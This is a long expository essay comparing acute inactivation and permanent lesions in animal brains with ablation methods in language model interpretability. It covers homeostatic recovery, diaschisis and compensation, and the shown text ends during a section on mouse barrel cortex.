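# Acute inactivation, permanent lesions and compensation in brains and language models

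## Inferring what a part does by removing it

For about two hundred years, neuroscientists have worked out what parts of the brain do by removing them and seeing which abilities are lost. They can destroy an area, which makes a permanent lesion, or silence it with light, drugs or cold for anything from milliseconds to hours and then let it recover, which is called acute inactivation. The two methods can give different results. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports that rats and songbirds lose a learned skill when experimenters silence a certain brain area, but animals that have permanently lost the same area keep the skill or recover it within days without practising. Researchers who study language models face a related difficulty, because they also switch off parts, which they call ablation, and infer what those parts do from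 what breaks.

### The inference and its converse

Write X for the part and B for the behaviour. The usual reasoning has four steps:

1. Remove X and leave everything else as it was.
2. B fails.
3. So B depends on X.
4. So X performs a computation, or stores a memory, that B needs.

The converse covers the case where nothing happens: remove X, find that B survives, and conclude that X does not contribute to B.

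In the classical form of lesion inference, an element counts as a cause of a behaviour if damage to it produces a deficit (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022, *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*). A stricter version, the double dissociation, requires two areas and two behaviours, with each lesion impairing a different behaviour and sparing the other. *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry*, a review of methods, describes the inference in terms of necessity, in that inhibiting a circuit reveals whether a behaviour needs it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, finds that most causal work on language models relies on the same idea and traces it to the philosopher David Lewis, for whom an event E causally depends on C if E would have happened given C and would not have happened without it.

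Lewis's definition covers steps 1 to 3. Step 4 is an addition, and many of the problems start there, because B may need X to be active without using anything that X computes. Unplugging a radio stops the music, for example, even though the plug doesn't store the tune. Otchy and colleagues use two terms from genetics to make this distinction. An area has a permissive role if its activity lets other circuits work but supplies no information that the behaviour needs, and an instructive role if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour uses.

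Step 1 is also unreliable. Removing X from a densely connected system changes the rest of the system, because X's neighbours lose the input X was sending them. The converse inference has a separate problem, because B working after X is removed does not show that B worked without X before.

### Two toy circuits

The threshold circuit is a hypothetical example with a single unit that fires when its total drive reaches 5. The unit's own input adds 4 when present, and area A always adds another 3.

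| State of the circuit | Threshold | Drive when the input is present | Drive when the input is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | 7: fires | 3: silent |
| A silenced | 5 | 4: silent | 0: silent |
| A silenced, threshold lowered | 3.5 | 4: fires | 0: silent |

In the intact circuit, the unit fires exactly when its input arrives. A's role is permissive. Its contribution never varies, so it carries no information about when the unit should fire. Silencing A removes the output, and the four steps then lead to the false conclusion that A computes something the output needs. The lost output is an off-target effect, a change in behaviour that comes from disturbing parts other than the one the experimenter meant to test.

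If the threshold drops to 3.5, the unit again follows its input perfectly, even though A is still gone and nothing has been relearned. (It would still do so if A returned, since A's 3 units alone fall short of 3.5.) When the activity of real neurons drops, they may adjust their excitability or their synapses to bring it back toward its usual level. Recovery of a function in this way, without practice, is called homeostatic recovery. Otchy and colleagues simulated this process in the songbird's song circuit by lowering a neuron's threshold by a millionth of a volt each time it failed to fire during a song.

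The either-or circuit has two units, P and Q. Both are active whenever an input arrives, and either is enough to produce the output, so removing just one changes nothing. By the converse inference, that a part contributes nothing if removing it changes nothing, neither unit contributes, which would leave the output with no cause. Their contribution shows only when both are removed. Mueller calls this overdetermination and argues that tests that remove one thing at a time will systematically miss such causes.

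Timing makes this problem worse. Suppose Q needs a few days before it can replace P. An experimenter who tests immediately after removing P will see a failure and correctly conclude that P contributes to the behaviour, but one who waits a week will see normal behaviour and wrongly conclude that it doesn't. In the threshold circuit, the early test is misleading and the later one is correct. So when a skill fails at first and later returns, the missing area may or may not have contributed to it.

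Eye movements in monkeys show how hard it can be to tell which account applies. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) reports that destroying one of these areas causes only temporary deficits, while destroying both causes lasting ones, which looks like an either-or circuit. Other experimenters temporarily silenced the colliculus with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and stimulated the frontal eye field electrically. This evoked eye movements in only about half of the cases, and their endpoints were abnormally scattered. Bell and Bultitude take this to mean that the surviving area can compensate, but only after a delay. That seems reasonable, though a sudden loss of some of the brainstem neurons' usual input, as in the threshold circuit, would produce much the same result.

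A few researchers have tried this inference on systems whose workings they could look up. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip from an early Atari console, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors mattered for only one game, which by the usual reasoning suggests there might be a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call that finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a particular game needs. This error is milder than the one in the threshold circuit, because the transistor does contribute to a computation the game uses. The mistake is to describe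 that computation in terms of the game that failed.

Fakhar and Hilgetag studied a small artificial network that they had evolved to play the game Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. Its connection weights stayed fixed, so it could not recover between the damage and the test. Removing one neuron, number 0, along with all 11 of its connections barely changed the score. But cutting only the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection. Neuron 0 without this loop probably interferes with the rest of the network, which it can't do once removed. When Fakhar and Hilgetag instead averaged each neuron's contribution over many combinations of removals, neuron 0 was the most important. The number of possible combinations doubles with every part added, so they had to use a sample. Results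 from one tiny network also don't show how common such reversals are in brains.

### What each brain method leaves time for

The choice of method matters because the timing of a test can reverse its conclusion. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, compare the timescales of the methods used on auditory cortex, and Bell and Bultitude do the same for work in monkeys. The table combines their figures, and its last column is partly based on the mechanisms described above.

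| Method | How it works | Timescale | What it leaves time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optogenetic silencing | Light acts on proteins that genetic methods have put into neurons | Milliseconds, up to hours with some proteins | Shifts of activity in connected neurons; in brief trials, hardly any learning |
| Cooling | A chilled loop or probe on the brain's surface reduces firing | Minutes to take hold; firing can need up to an hour to return | A change of strategy within a session |
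| Muscimol | The drug activates receptors for GABA, an inhibitory transmitter | 10 to 20 minutes to full effect, then hours, with traces up to a day later | A change of strategy; perhaps the start of homeostatic recovery |
| Permanent lesion | Suction or a toxin destroys the tissue | Permanent, with days to weeks before the first test | Homeostatic recovery, relearning, new strategies, rerouting through other areas, and decay of connected areas |

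*Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex by optogenetic stimulation* describes optogenetics as the fastest reversible method available, and argues that speed matters because an animal that fails at its task will start trying other ways to earn the reward. However, *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* reports that silencing in mouse cortex spreads about a millimetre, farther than the light itself, because the silenced neurons stop exciting the ones around them. This is the same effect as in the threshold circuit. When the light goes off, the neurons typically rebound with a burst of extra activity. Some adjustment can also happen within a few milliseconds. Slonina and colleagues describe an experiment in which suppressing inhibitory cells in one layer of cortex raised the activity of inhibitory cells in other layers almost immediately.

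With drugs and cooling, the experimenter can limit the time an animal has to compensate by keeping the test short. Otchy and colleagues gave their muscimol-treated rats only ten minutes on the task, to keep them from learning a way around the deficit. Slonina and colleagues point out that continuing to reward correct answers while the area is inactivated may also train a substitute strategy.

Lesions allow for everything in the last column, so the usual objection is that the survival of B proves little. Slonina and colleagues therefore see temporary methods as a better guide to what an area normally takes part in, as opposed to what a behaviour strictly requires. Otchy and colleagues accept that short silencing gives animals little chance to compensate, but object that it also gives the neighbouring circuits no chance to settle. The threshold circuit supports this objection, because over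 a short enough test, a lost computation and a lost background drive look identical.

### The parts of a language model and the ways to ablate them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the standard design, each token position has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes through a stack of layers. Every component takes the stream as input and adds its own output to it, so a later component works on the sum of all the earlier outputs. The two main kinds of component are attention heads, which bring in information from other token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every possible next token, and turns the scores into probabilities. In one of Mueller's examples,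 the text so far is "The manager", and a model that gets the grammar right will give "is" a higher logit than "are".

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each component does with its input. These weights stay fixed during both ordinary use and ablation. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical procedure, which multiplies a component's output by zero just before it would enter the residual stream and changes no learned parameter. The model's thresholds therefore cannot drift after the ablation, and the model cannot relearn through practice. Any compensation must happen while the model is processing the same text. Later components often do offset part of the loss, an effect called self-repair (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024).

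The experimenter must also choose what replaces the missing output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write A(x) for a component's value on input x. An ablation replaces A(x) with another value, and the rest of the model runs as usual with that value.

- Zero ablation puts 0 in place of A(x).
- Mean ablation puts in the average of A over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in A(x′), the value the component takes on another input x′ drawn at random from that set.

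People draw the same inference about language models as about the brain. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls zero ablation "a clear test of necessity" and cites a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues that tested the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed very little. The either-or circuit suggests some caution about that result, since removing a head would have little effect whether the head did nothing or another head duplicated its work. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) is more cautious and treats a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the head under complete removal.

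That qualification matters because a head's output has an average and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation keeps the average. In the threshold circuit, A's output is constant, so zero ablation of A stops the unit from firing, much as silencing does, while mean ablation restores the same drive of 3 and the unit keeps firing. In the either-or circuit, the choice of ablation makes no difference because Q produces the output whatever value replaces P's output.

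## Skills lost when a brain area is silenced and kept when it is destroyed

In the threshold circuit, silencing area A stops an output that A does not help compute. Otchy and colleagues found what looks like a biological version of this circuit in rats, partly by accident, and then another in zebra finches.

### Rats with and without motor cortex

The rats' task came from an earlier experiment in the same Harvard laboratory, led by Bence Ölveczky. A thirsty rat earns water by pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. This takes precise timing but little dexterity, and with training each rat settles on its own sequence of paw movements to fill the interval. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, trained rats to this point and then destroyed their motor cortex, which neuroscientists widely credit with both learning and carrying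 out skilled movements. The lesions had no discernible effect, and on their first day back at the lever the rats moved in the same distinctive ways as before.

Rats whose motor cortex was lesioned before training, however, never learned the precise sequences. Ölveczky (2015), in slides for a talk, lists 15 intact rats and 11 with lesions in this comparison. Kawai and colleagues suggest that motor cortex trains circuits deeper in the brain during learning, and that these circuits can then carry out the skill without it.

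This result does not extend to all motor skills. In Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), Ölveczky says that damage to motor cortex often severely impairs fine, dexterous movements, and that many researchers, including his own group, had wrongly generalised from those movements to all skills. The result may not hold for every sequence of simple movements either. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution* (2024), Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues trained rats on sequences of three movements and concluded that the role of motor cortex depends on how much flexibility the task requires. The two-press task requires very little, because the rat repeats one fixed sequence.

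Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the preferred paw, and alternated muscimol days with days of salt solution alone. A trial counted as successful if the interval came within 20% of the target (560 to 840 milliseconds for a 700-millisecond target). Salt solution made no difference to the success rate (P = 0.99), but muscimol cut it sharply (P = 0.0002) and disrupted the paw movements. When two of the rats received two and four times the usual volume, they made a few single presses and earned no water.

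In another five rats, Otchy and colleagues activated motor cortex instead of silencing it. They used a virus to put Chrimson, a protein that makes neurons fire under red light, into about 31% of the neurons in the injected part. In roughly 30% of trials, the first lever press switched on a small lamp above the brain. The light produced no visible movement in a resting rat, but it interfered with the skill whether it lasted a full second (five rats) or only 50 milliseconds (three rats), and the longer pulse interfered more. Motor cortex activity at the wrong moment is therefore enough to disrupt the skill, even without silencing.

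Muscimol did more harm than the lesions even though it seems to have reached less tissue, which makes it less likely that the drug worked by leaking into areas the lesions had spared. Otchy and colleagues estimated the drug's spread from older studies, in which ten times the volume had affected 4 to 14 cubic millimetres of tissue. The lesions that left the skill intact were larger than 23 cubic millimetres. They also injected the same volume of a fluorescent dye into one rat, and the dye stayed well within the area that the lesions had covered.

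One rat went through both procedures. It had received the weakest muscimol solution, at 1/25 of the usual concentration, because the usual dose left it with hardly any successful trials to analyse. Even the weak dose impaired it. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Ölveczky accidentally damaged the rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to complete the lesion with a toxin. When the researchers put the rat back at the lever ten days later, it performed as well as before. For this rat, the difference between the two results can't be due to the muscimol group happening to rely on motor cortex more than the lesion group did.

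### Ruling out relearning

Even if all of this is true, motor cortex could still run the skill. Rats with lesions might perform well because they relearned the task without motor cortex, while rats on muscimol might fail because their ten-minute test left no time to relearn it.

This account requires practice, so Otchy and colleagues chose skills that they could stop the animals from practising. That would be very hard with a basic function such as seeing or moving the eyes, which an animal practises whenever it is awake. A rat needs a lever to practise the lever task, and the lesioned rats had none until their first test, five to ten days after surgery. The lesioned rats also used their old movements, whereas a rat that had relearned the task would probably have arrived at a new solution.

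Kawai and colleagues found that untrained rats without motor cortex cannot learn the task. This makes it even less likely that trained rats relearned it after losing their motor cortex.

These results don't rule out a change that needs no practice, so *Scientific American* overstates the conclusion when it says the brain cannot switch to another circuit unless the animal practises. Another area could hold a dormant copy of the sequence and take over after a few days of rest, like unit Q in the either-or circuit when it needs time to replace P. In that case, motor cortex would have been contributing all along. Otchy and colleagues could not test this in the rats, because nobody had yet identified the circuits that run the lever skill, and they made no recordings downstream of motor cortex.

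Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, later found part of such a circuit. The striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, receives input from both motor cortex and the thalamus. Rats needed the neurons that connect motor cortex to the striatum to learn the task, but silencing those neurons afterwards did not affect performance. Silencing the neurons that connect the thalamus to the striatum destroyed the skill. The rats fell back on pressing typical of their species and could not relearn the task. This supports the idea that the trained skill is stored below the cortex. It doesn't show how muscimol disrupted the skill, because motor cortex also sends signals to the cerebellum, brainstem and other areas, and the drug silenced all of these connections at once.

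### Zebra finches with and without Nif

Otchy and colleagues studied zebra finches because researchers had already mapped the circuits that control their song. An adult male sings one courtship song, built from a short sequence of syllables called a motif. The motif differs from bird to bird but hardly varies each time a bird sings it. An area called HVC is essential to the song and appears to generate its timing. Another area, Nif, sends HVC excitatory input, which makes HVC neurons more likely to fire. A 2005 lesion study had shown that birds can still sing their song after Nif is destroyed.

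Otchy and colleagues first repeated that finding. They destroyed all of Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, using a toxin that kills neurons by overexciting them. The birds did not sing on the first day, but they started again two days after surgery, and their song was much as it had been. The duration and noisiness of the syllables did not change significantly on any day tested, though with only five birds, the test could have missed a small change.

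Five other birds received muscimol in Nif on both sides of the brain while awake. They typically sang within 20 minutes, but their song had lost its structure. It resembled subsong, the variable babbling of young birds that have just begun to learn. Adults also produce subsong after losing HVC, and the injected birds' syllables had about the same spread of durations as those of birds with HVC lesions. Otchy and colleagues inferred that silencing Nif had disabled HVC.

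To test whether muscimol had disrupted the song by spreading into HVC, the researchers injected the same dose 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, closer to HVC, in five birds. The song did not change. In two birds, they injected a third of the dose into Nif itself, and this disrupted the song as much as the full dose had. One bird's song had broken down within three minutes of the injection. If the drug had acted by spreading into HVC, the injections closer to HVC should have disrupted the song more, and the smaller doses should have disrupted it less.

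The one contrary result comes from Naie and Hahnloser, who reported in 2011 that inactivating Nif in adult birds had no obvious effect on song structure. Otchy and colleagues consider that finding tentative because the volume of drug the adult birds received is uncertain and experiments in young birds gave conflicting results. All of their own injections into Nif severely degraded the song. It would still be useful for a laboratory with no stake in either result to repeat the experiment.

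### Recording from HVC as it loses its input

Ordinary surgery stops a finch from singing for a day or two, which is when Otchy and colleagues expected HVC to recover. So they implanted electrodes in Nif and HVC on the right side of the brain in 11 birds. Once a bird had healed and was singing, they destroyed tissue by passing a current through the Nif electrode for 30 to 40 seconds, and kept recording from HVC as they did so.

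Only 4 of the 11 birds lost more than 80% of Nif, and nearly all of the analysis uses only those four. The unsuccessful lesions in the other birds served as a control. Every bird had received about the same current, so if the current itself had disrupted HVC, the small lesions should have had as much effect as the large ones. Instead, the more of Nif a bird lost, the less its HVC activity during song resembled the pattern from before the lesion (a correlation of −0.91 across the 11 birds).

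| What they measured | Straight after the lesion | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| HVC firing when the bird is not singing | Dramatic drop | Time constant of 3.4 hours, so the shortfall shrinks by about 63% every 3.4 hours |
| Structure of the song | Some songs unrecognisable when singing resumed, on average 1.3 hours later | By the second day |
| Pattern of HVC activity during song | Similar from one rendition to the next, but very different from before | By the third day, to within the recordings' normal drift |

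The songs were less degraded than under muscimol, probably because the left Nif was still working. On these figures, HVC regained most of its resting activity within about half a day, but the song and the firing pattern behind it took much longer to recover, so the repair must involve more than restoring the overall firing rate. Otchy and colleagues found that the strength of HVC's activity during song recovered mainly in the daytime and its pattern mainly overnight. They connect this to a theory that synapses strengthen during waking and scale back during sleep. The day-night contrast is uncertain, though, because the daytime improvement in the pattern only just missed statistical significance (P = 0.053) in a group of four.

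These four birds were singing again within hours, so they had practice during the recovery. The evidence for recovery without practice comes from the birds with lesions on both sides, which did not sing until the second day. Otchy and colleagues did not record from HVC in those birds or in the birds given muscimol. The claim that one process explains the muscimol effect, the silent recovery and the recorded recovery is therefore an inference across three groups of birds. It is a good inference because HVC activity and song were both disturbed in the four recorded birds, and both then recovered.

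### A chain that stalls and repairs itself

To test whether homeostatic recovery could explain this, Otchy and colleagues simulated HVC as a chain of 1,200 neurons in 80 groups of 15. Each neuron excites every neuron in the next group. A brief pulse to the first group starts a wave of firing that passes down the chain, and one complete pass counts as one motif. The connections between groups store the order of the song.

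Each neuron has a voltage V, which changes according to

C dV/dt = −g(V − V₀) + I_chain + I_Nif + noise

Here C is the neuron's capacity to store charge, g is the rate at which charge leaks out, and V₀ is −60 millivolts, the level V settles at without input. I_chain is the current from the previous group, and I_Nif is the current from Nif. When V reaches −50 millivolts, the neuron fires a burst of four spikes.

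In the model, Nif's current averages 97 nanoamps per square centimetre. Dividing that by the leak conductance, 0.1 millisiemens per square centimetre, gives a rise of 0.97 millivolts, about a tenth of the 10 millivolts between rest and threshold. The previous group has to supply the remainder.

Without Nif, the neurons start each song about a millivolt further from threshold. Input from the previous group takes longer to make them fire, and these delays add up over 80 groups, so the song slows down. Some neurons don't fire at all, and if too many in one group stay silent, the next group receives too little input, the wave dies out and the song stops early.

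As in the threshold circuit, a neuron's firing threshold falls by a millionth of a volt after each song in which it stays silent. The threshold rises by the same amount if the neuron fires more than eight spikes or two bursts, which keeps the chain from becoming overexcitable. At this rate, a neuron would need about 970 silent songs to make up for its average loss. In the simulations, songs became faster and were completed more often as the thresholds fell. Otchy and colleagues also tried reducing the leak, so that the same input moves the voltage further, and strengthening the synapses onto neurons that failed to fire. Both worked about as well as lowering the threshold.

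None of the three rules restores the pattern of Nif's input. In the model, that input varies over the course of a song and from neuron to neuron, and it repeats identically every time. But the chain needs only the extra excitation the input provides, so Nif's role in the model is permissive.

The simulations predicted that birds without Nif would at first sing more slowly and stop early more often, and that both problems would fade. Otchy and colleagues measured early stops by dividing the number of complete motifs by the number of times the bird sang the first syllable. In birds with lesions on one side, this completion rate fell significantly on the day of the lesion and returned to normal the next day. In birds with lesions on both sides, the change was not significant (P = 0.07), but those birds did not sing on the first day, when most early stops would have occurred.

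The song slowed in both groups, as predicted. It stayed significantly slower for four days after lesions on one side and for all seven days of measurement after lesions on both. A bird whose syllables seemed normal on the second day had therefore not fully recovered. The prediction that the tempo would recover held clearly only for the birds that had lost Nif on one side. Otchy and colleagues describe the recovery as full, which is true of the structure of the syllables but does not fit the tempo of the birds that lost Nif on both sides.

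In the model, the slowing and the early stops follow from the chain's loss of excitation, with or without homeostasis. Only the recovery bears on the homeostatic repair rule, and any process that gradually restored the missing excitation would produce much the same curve. Otchy and colleagues chose the model's parameters to approximate their results, and they say they cannot exclude other mechanisms. The model also makes its adjustments song by song, while the birds with lesions on both sides recovered most of their song before they sang again. For the rule to apply to them, their neurons must have adjusted in response to activity outside singing, which is plausible but not included in the model. Some independent support comes from crustaceans. Their circuit for a gut rhythm recovers in a similar way after losing its input, and researchers also suspect homeostatic changes in its neurons.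 Direct evidence would require measuring the thresholds or synapses of HVC neurons before and after the loss of Nif.

### Diaschisis

Brown-Séquard proposed in the 1870s that part of the deficit after brain damage comes from the damage's effects on distant areas (Carrera and Tononi, 2014, *Diaschisis*). Constantin von Monakow later coined the word diaschisis for these remote effects, and in 1914 he defined it by four criteria: a lesion in one place, a loss of excitability in another, a broken connection between the two, and a gradual lessening of the effect.

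Carrera and Tononi define diaschisis more broadly, as any change that a local injury directly causes in how a distant area works, if the change correlates with behaviour and tends to return to normal. Their definition includes increases in activity and changes in how strongly distant areas are connected. They distinguish diaschisis from vicariation, in which intact areas take over the function of the damaged one, but concede that the two are hard to tell apart because the brain may start to reorganise immediately.

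The finches with Nif lesions meet all four of von Monakow's criteria for diaschisis. The term does not strictly apply to muscimol, because the drug causes no injury, but its immediate effect on HVC should be similar to that of a lesion.

The evidence that diaschisis affects patients' behaviour is mixed. Damage below the cortex can cause symptoms like those of damage to the cortex itself. Carrera and Tononi describe a patient with a stroke in the thalamus and severe amnesia, whose brain scan showed reduced metabolism in the posterior cingulate cortex. But after strokes in the cortex, the opposite side of the cerebellum often becomes less active with no clear symptoms. In some patients, metabolism in the opposite hemisphere did not fall until days or weeks after the stroke, when they were already getting better. Because of findings like these, diaschisis fell out of mainstream research for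 years, until studies of connections between brain areas found changes that matched patients' deficits and recovery more closely.

The finch recordings are valuable because they track the distant area and the behaviour in the same animals, hour by hour, from before the injury. Otchy and colleagues suggest that homeostatic changes may also explain why some stroke patients improve without rehabilitation. This is reasonable, but human strokes damage far more varied tissue than a nucleus of 0.035 cubic millimetres, and patients practise many of the affected abilities in daily life even without rehabilitation.

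### Responses in 2015 and a later test in finches

Nobody quoted at the time disputed the results. Südhof (2015), in *Experimental mismatch in neural circuits*, wrote that the difference between acute and chronic manipulations raises new questions about how best to analyse circuits. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, told Scientific American that the difference did not surprise him, because the brain operates on several timescales and any one manipulation may show only a piece of the picture. His point is fair, but it doesn't help an experimenter who has used only one manipulation work out which piece it showed. Richard Mooney, who studies songbirds at Duke University, advised particular care when using brief manipulations to map circuits about which nothing is known. In the finches, Otchy and colleagues could recognise the muscimol result as misleading because the lesion study already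 existed. Ölveczky himself said that other studies were not necessarily wrong, but that showing a circuit can affect a behaviour does not show that it normally does.

A decade later, in the preprint *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025) used light to excite the endings of Nif's neurons inside HVC while the birds sang. They did this for 200 milliseconds or a full second, and the song did not change. The protein they used, eGtACR1, silences neurons when light falls on their cell bodies, and Trusel and colleagues used it that way in another area, but in the endings of finch neurons it triggers the release of signals. The experiment therefore added input from Nif, whereas muscimol had removed it, so it did not test the claim about silencing.

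This result does support the idea that Nif supplies no information the adult song needs, since a burst of meaningless input should have disrupted any information it was sending. It also shows that suddenly disturbing a permissive input does not always have an off-target effect. The chain may tolerate extra excitation better than a shortage, or the light may have added too little to affect the song. Trusel and colleagues confirmed that the light raised HVC's activity, but they tested this in anaesthetised birds. When they excited HVC's own neurons directly for just 10 to 50 milliseconds, the song broke off about 87% of the time.

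Their lesions fit the earlier account more closely. They destroyed Nif, two other forebrain areas that excite HVC, and a fourth area called lMAN in the same birds, so that the other forebrain inputs could not compensate for the loss of Nif. The quality of the motif dropped and then quickly recovered. HVC can evidently produce the song without any of these areas, though in these birds it still received input from the thalamus.

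Later evidence fits the simple chain in the 2015 model less well. Trusel and colleagues found that HVC neurons of one main type mostly excite neurons of another type and rarely each other. In their new model, local inhibition behind the activity pushes it forward. They used the model to simulate bursts of excitation and weakened connections within HVC, but not the loss of Nif. A chain with inhibition might respond differently to that loss, since a drop in excitation would also reduce the inhibition it drives.

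Trusel and colleagues also found that permanent lesions can have off-target effects. Earlier researchers had destroyed Uva, the part of the thalamus that feeds HVC, by passing a current through it, and some birds stopped singing their courtship song. The current also destroys nerve fibres that pass through the area, including some that carry commands for the song. Trusel and colleagues used toxins to kill the neurons instead. Birds that lost about 88% of Uva but kept the surrounding thalamus were singing their motif again within about a week, although they often failed to start it. Birds that lost the surrounding thalamus but kept most of Uva could no longer sing the motif at all.

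## How brains recover a function after losing a contributing area

In the finches, silencing Nif was misleading, and destroying it gave a better indication of its role. Many neuroscientists, in contrast, interpret such mismatches as evidence of compensation. They think silencing correctly shows that the intact animal uses the area, and that an animal with a lesion copes only because another part of the brain has taken over.

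### The case for trusting acute inactivation

In 2011, Goshen and colleagues tested whether old memories still depend on the hippocampus. Mice that have received a shock in a particular box freeze when they return to it. Destroying the hippocampus weeks after the shock leaves this memory intact, which had suggested that old memories no longer depend on it. Goshen and colleagues instead used light to silence the excitatory cells of CA1, one part of the hippocampus, only while the mice were back in the box. This blocked recall of the shock. But when the silencing started about half an hour before the test and continued through it, the mice remembered the shock.

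O'Sullivan, Weible and Wehr (2019), in *Auditory Cortex Contributes to Discrimination of Pure Tones*, cite the brief silencing of the hippocampus as evidence that an intact structure can be critical to a function even though other pathways could support that function without it. On this view, half an hour is long enough for the brain to switch to those pathways. This switch would also explain why earlier studies with slow-acting drugs missed the role of the hippocampus.

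The result also fits the rival account, in which the sudden loss of CA1 disturbs other areas that hold the memory. If those areas settle within half an hour, longer silencing would again do less harm than brief silencing. Half an hour is fast compared with HVC's recovery in the finches, but circuits may settle at different rates.

The visual area MT provides a stronger case, because the deficit there depends on what the silenced neurons respond to. Each MT neuron responds best to motion in one direction. In 1988, Newsome and Paré trained monkeys to judge the direction of a cloud of flickering dots in which only some moved together, and then injected a toxin into MT. After the injection, the monkeys needed a much larger share of the dots to move together, while their ability to detect faint contrast hardly changed. Their motion judgements improved over the following days and weeks.

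In 2018, Fetsch and colleagues used light to silence small groups of MT neurons that preferred similar directions. This biased the monkeys' choices away from the direction those neurons preferred, and it also biased their confidence. A general loss of excitation would make a monkey worse at the task but wouldn't obviously cause this bias, so MT probably does supply information that the monkey uses. The bias faded over tens of minutes in each session, which hides MT's contribution. It was also largely absent when the dots and the silencing lasted longer than 350 milliseconds, so an experiment that used only long displays would have suggested that these neurons didn't matter.

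Jeurissen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022 in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of parietal cortex linked to such decisions. They silenced the area in one hemisphere in four monkeys, using drugs or genetically introduced receptors that a drug activates. The monkeys' decisions became biased, but the bias faded, quickly within a session and more slowly across sessions, even though the neurons were still silenced. This is weaker evidence for an instructive role than the MT result, because silencing one hemisphere could bias choices to one side simply by depriving that side's eye-movement circuits of excitation. The result does show that a brain can compensate for a silenced area without physical injury.

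Recordings from intact animals can also suggest that a mild deficit after a lesion reflects recovery. The retrosplenial cortex is often active when people remember places or find their way, yet lesions there often cause only mild deficits in rodents, or deficits that disappear with further training (Milczarek and Vann, 2020, *The retrosplenial cortex and long-term spatial memory*). In T-maze alternation, a standard test, a rat must choose the arm it did not choose last time. Rats with retrosplenial lesions do badly only when cues inside the maze conflict with cues in the surrounding room, but rats whose retrosplenial cortex is temporarily inactivated with muscimol do badly even on the standard version.

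So far, this looks like the lever task, and Milczarek and Vann concede that silencing may show only how interference spreads through a network. But they also describe imaging the same retrosplenial cells over many days as mice learned to find food in a maze. A stable pattern of active cells emerged with training and reappeared when the mice returned to the task after a 24-day break. The more faithfully the pattern returned, the better the mice performed. An area that supplied only background excitation would not need a task-specific pattern. The evidence is correlational and comes from a different maze, but it makes hidden compensation more likely here than in the finches.

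Neither a disturbance that fades nor another area taking over the function explains why temporary inactivation and permanent damage sometimes seem to have opposite effects. Bell and Bultitude describe work on people's ability to hold back eye movements. Permanent damage to the frontal eye field impairs this ability, while magnetic stimulation meant to temporarily inactivate the same area improves it. The magnetic pulses may not simply switch the area off.

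### Three routes to recovery

"Compensation" can refer to at least three processes besides homeostatic recovery. The animal can relearn the task through practice, perhaps with different cues or movements. It can switch to a parallel pathway that could already support the behaviour before the injury. Or, if the damage spared part of the area, the surviving cells there can take over the function of those that were lost.

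| Route | How fast it acts | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning through practice | Sessions to weeks | Performance rises gradually with practice and stays low without it; the animal may use new cues or movements |
| Switch to a parallel route | From less than a second to days | Performance returns suddenly; removing the second pathway as well brings the deficit back |
| Recruitment of cells in the same area | At once if quiet cells become active; days to weeks if synapses must change | Recordings show that surviving cells have changed their activity or inputs; destroying the rest of the area should undo the recovery |

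Real cases can combine these mechanisms. For example, a parallel route may exist before the loss but guide behaviour only after the animal has tried the task a few times without the lost area.

How complete recovery looks also depends on how hard the test is. Slonina and colleagues report that animals regain coarse discriminations sooner than fine ones after temporary inactivation of auditory cortex, and that lesions there can cause a lasting, mild to moderate increase in the smallest difference an animal can hear. An easy task can therefore show full recovery while the substitute is still worse than the original area. Slonina and colleagues also doubt other researchers' argument that recovery from a lesion proves an area's role was permissive. Other circuits could take over an instructive role too.

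### Mice that need a second session

Barrel cortex is the part of a mouse's brain that receives touch signals from its large whiskers. In *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex*, Hong, Lacefield and colleagues (2018) compared silencing and lesions of this area in a closely controlled task. A thirsty mouse worked in the dark with its head held still and all but one of the large whiskers on one side trimmed. The mouse held down a lever, and a pole then moved either within reach of the whisker or away from it. If the mouse felt the pole, it had to let go of the lever to earn water. Letting go when the pole was out of reach led to a timeout.

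The silencing experiment used ten mice carrying a protein that stops excitatory cortical neurons from firing under light. Recordings showed that the light blocked about 95% of these neurons' spikes. The mice became significantly worse at the task but stayed above chance. Seven mice without the protein performed normally under the same light.

High-speed video showed two reasons for the deficit. The mice swept the whisker less vigorously, so they touched the pole with less force and missed it on more trials. They also needed a stronger touch before they responded. An experimenter who recorded only right and wrong answers could easily have mistaken the movement problem for a sensory one.

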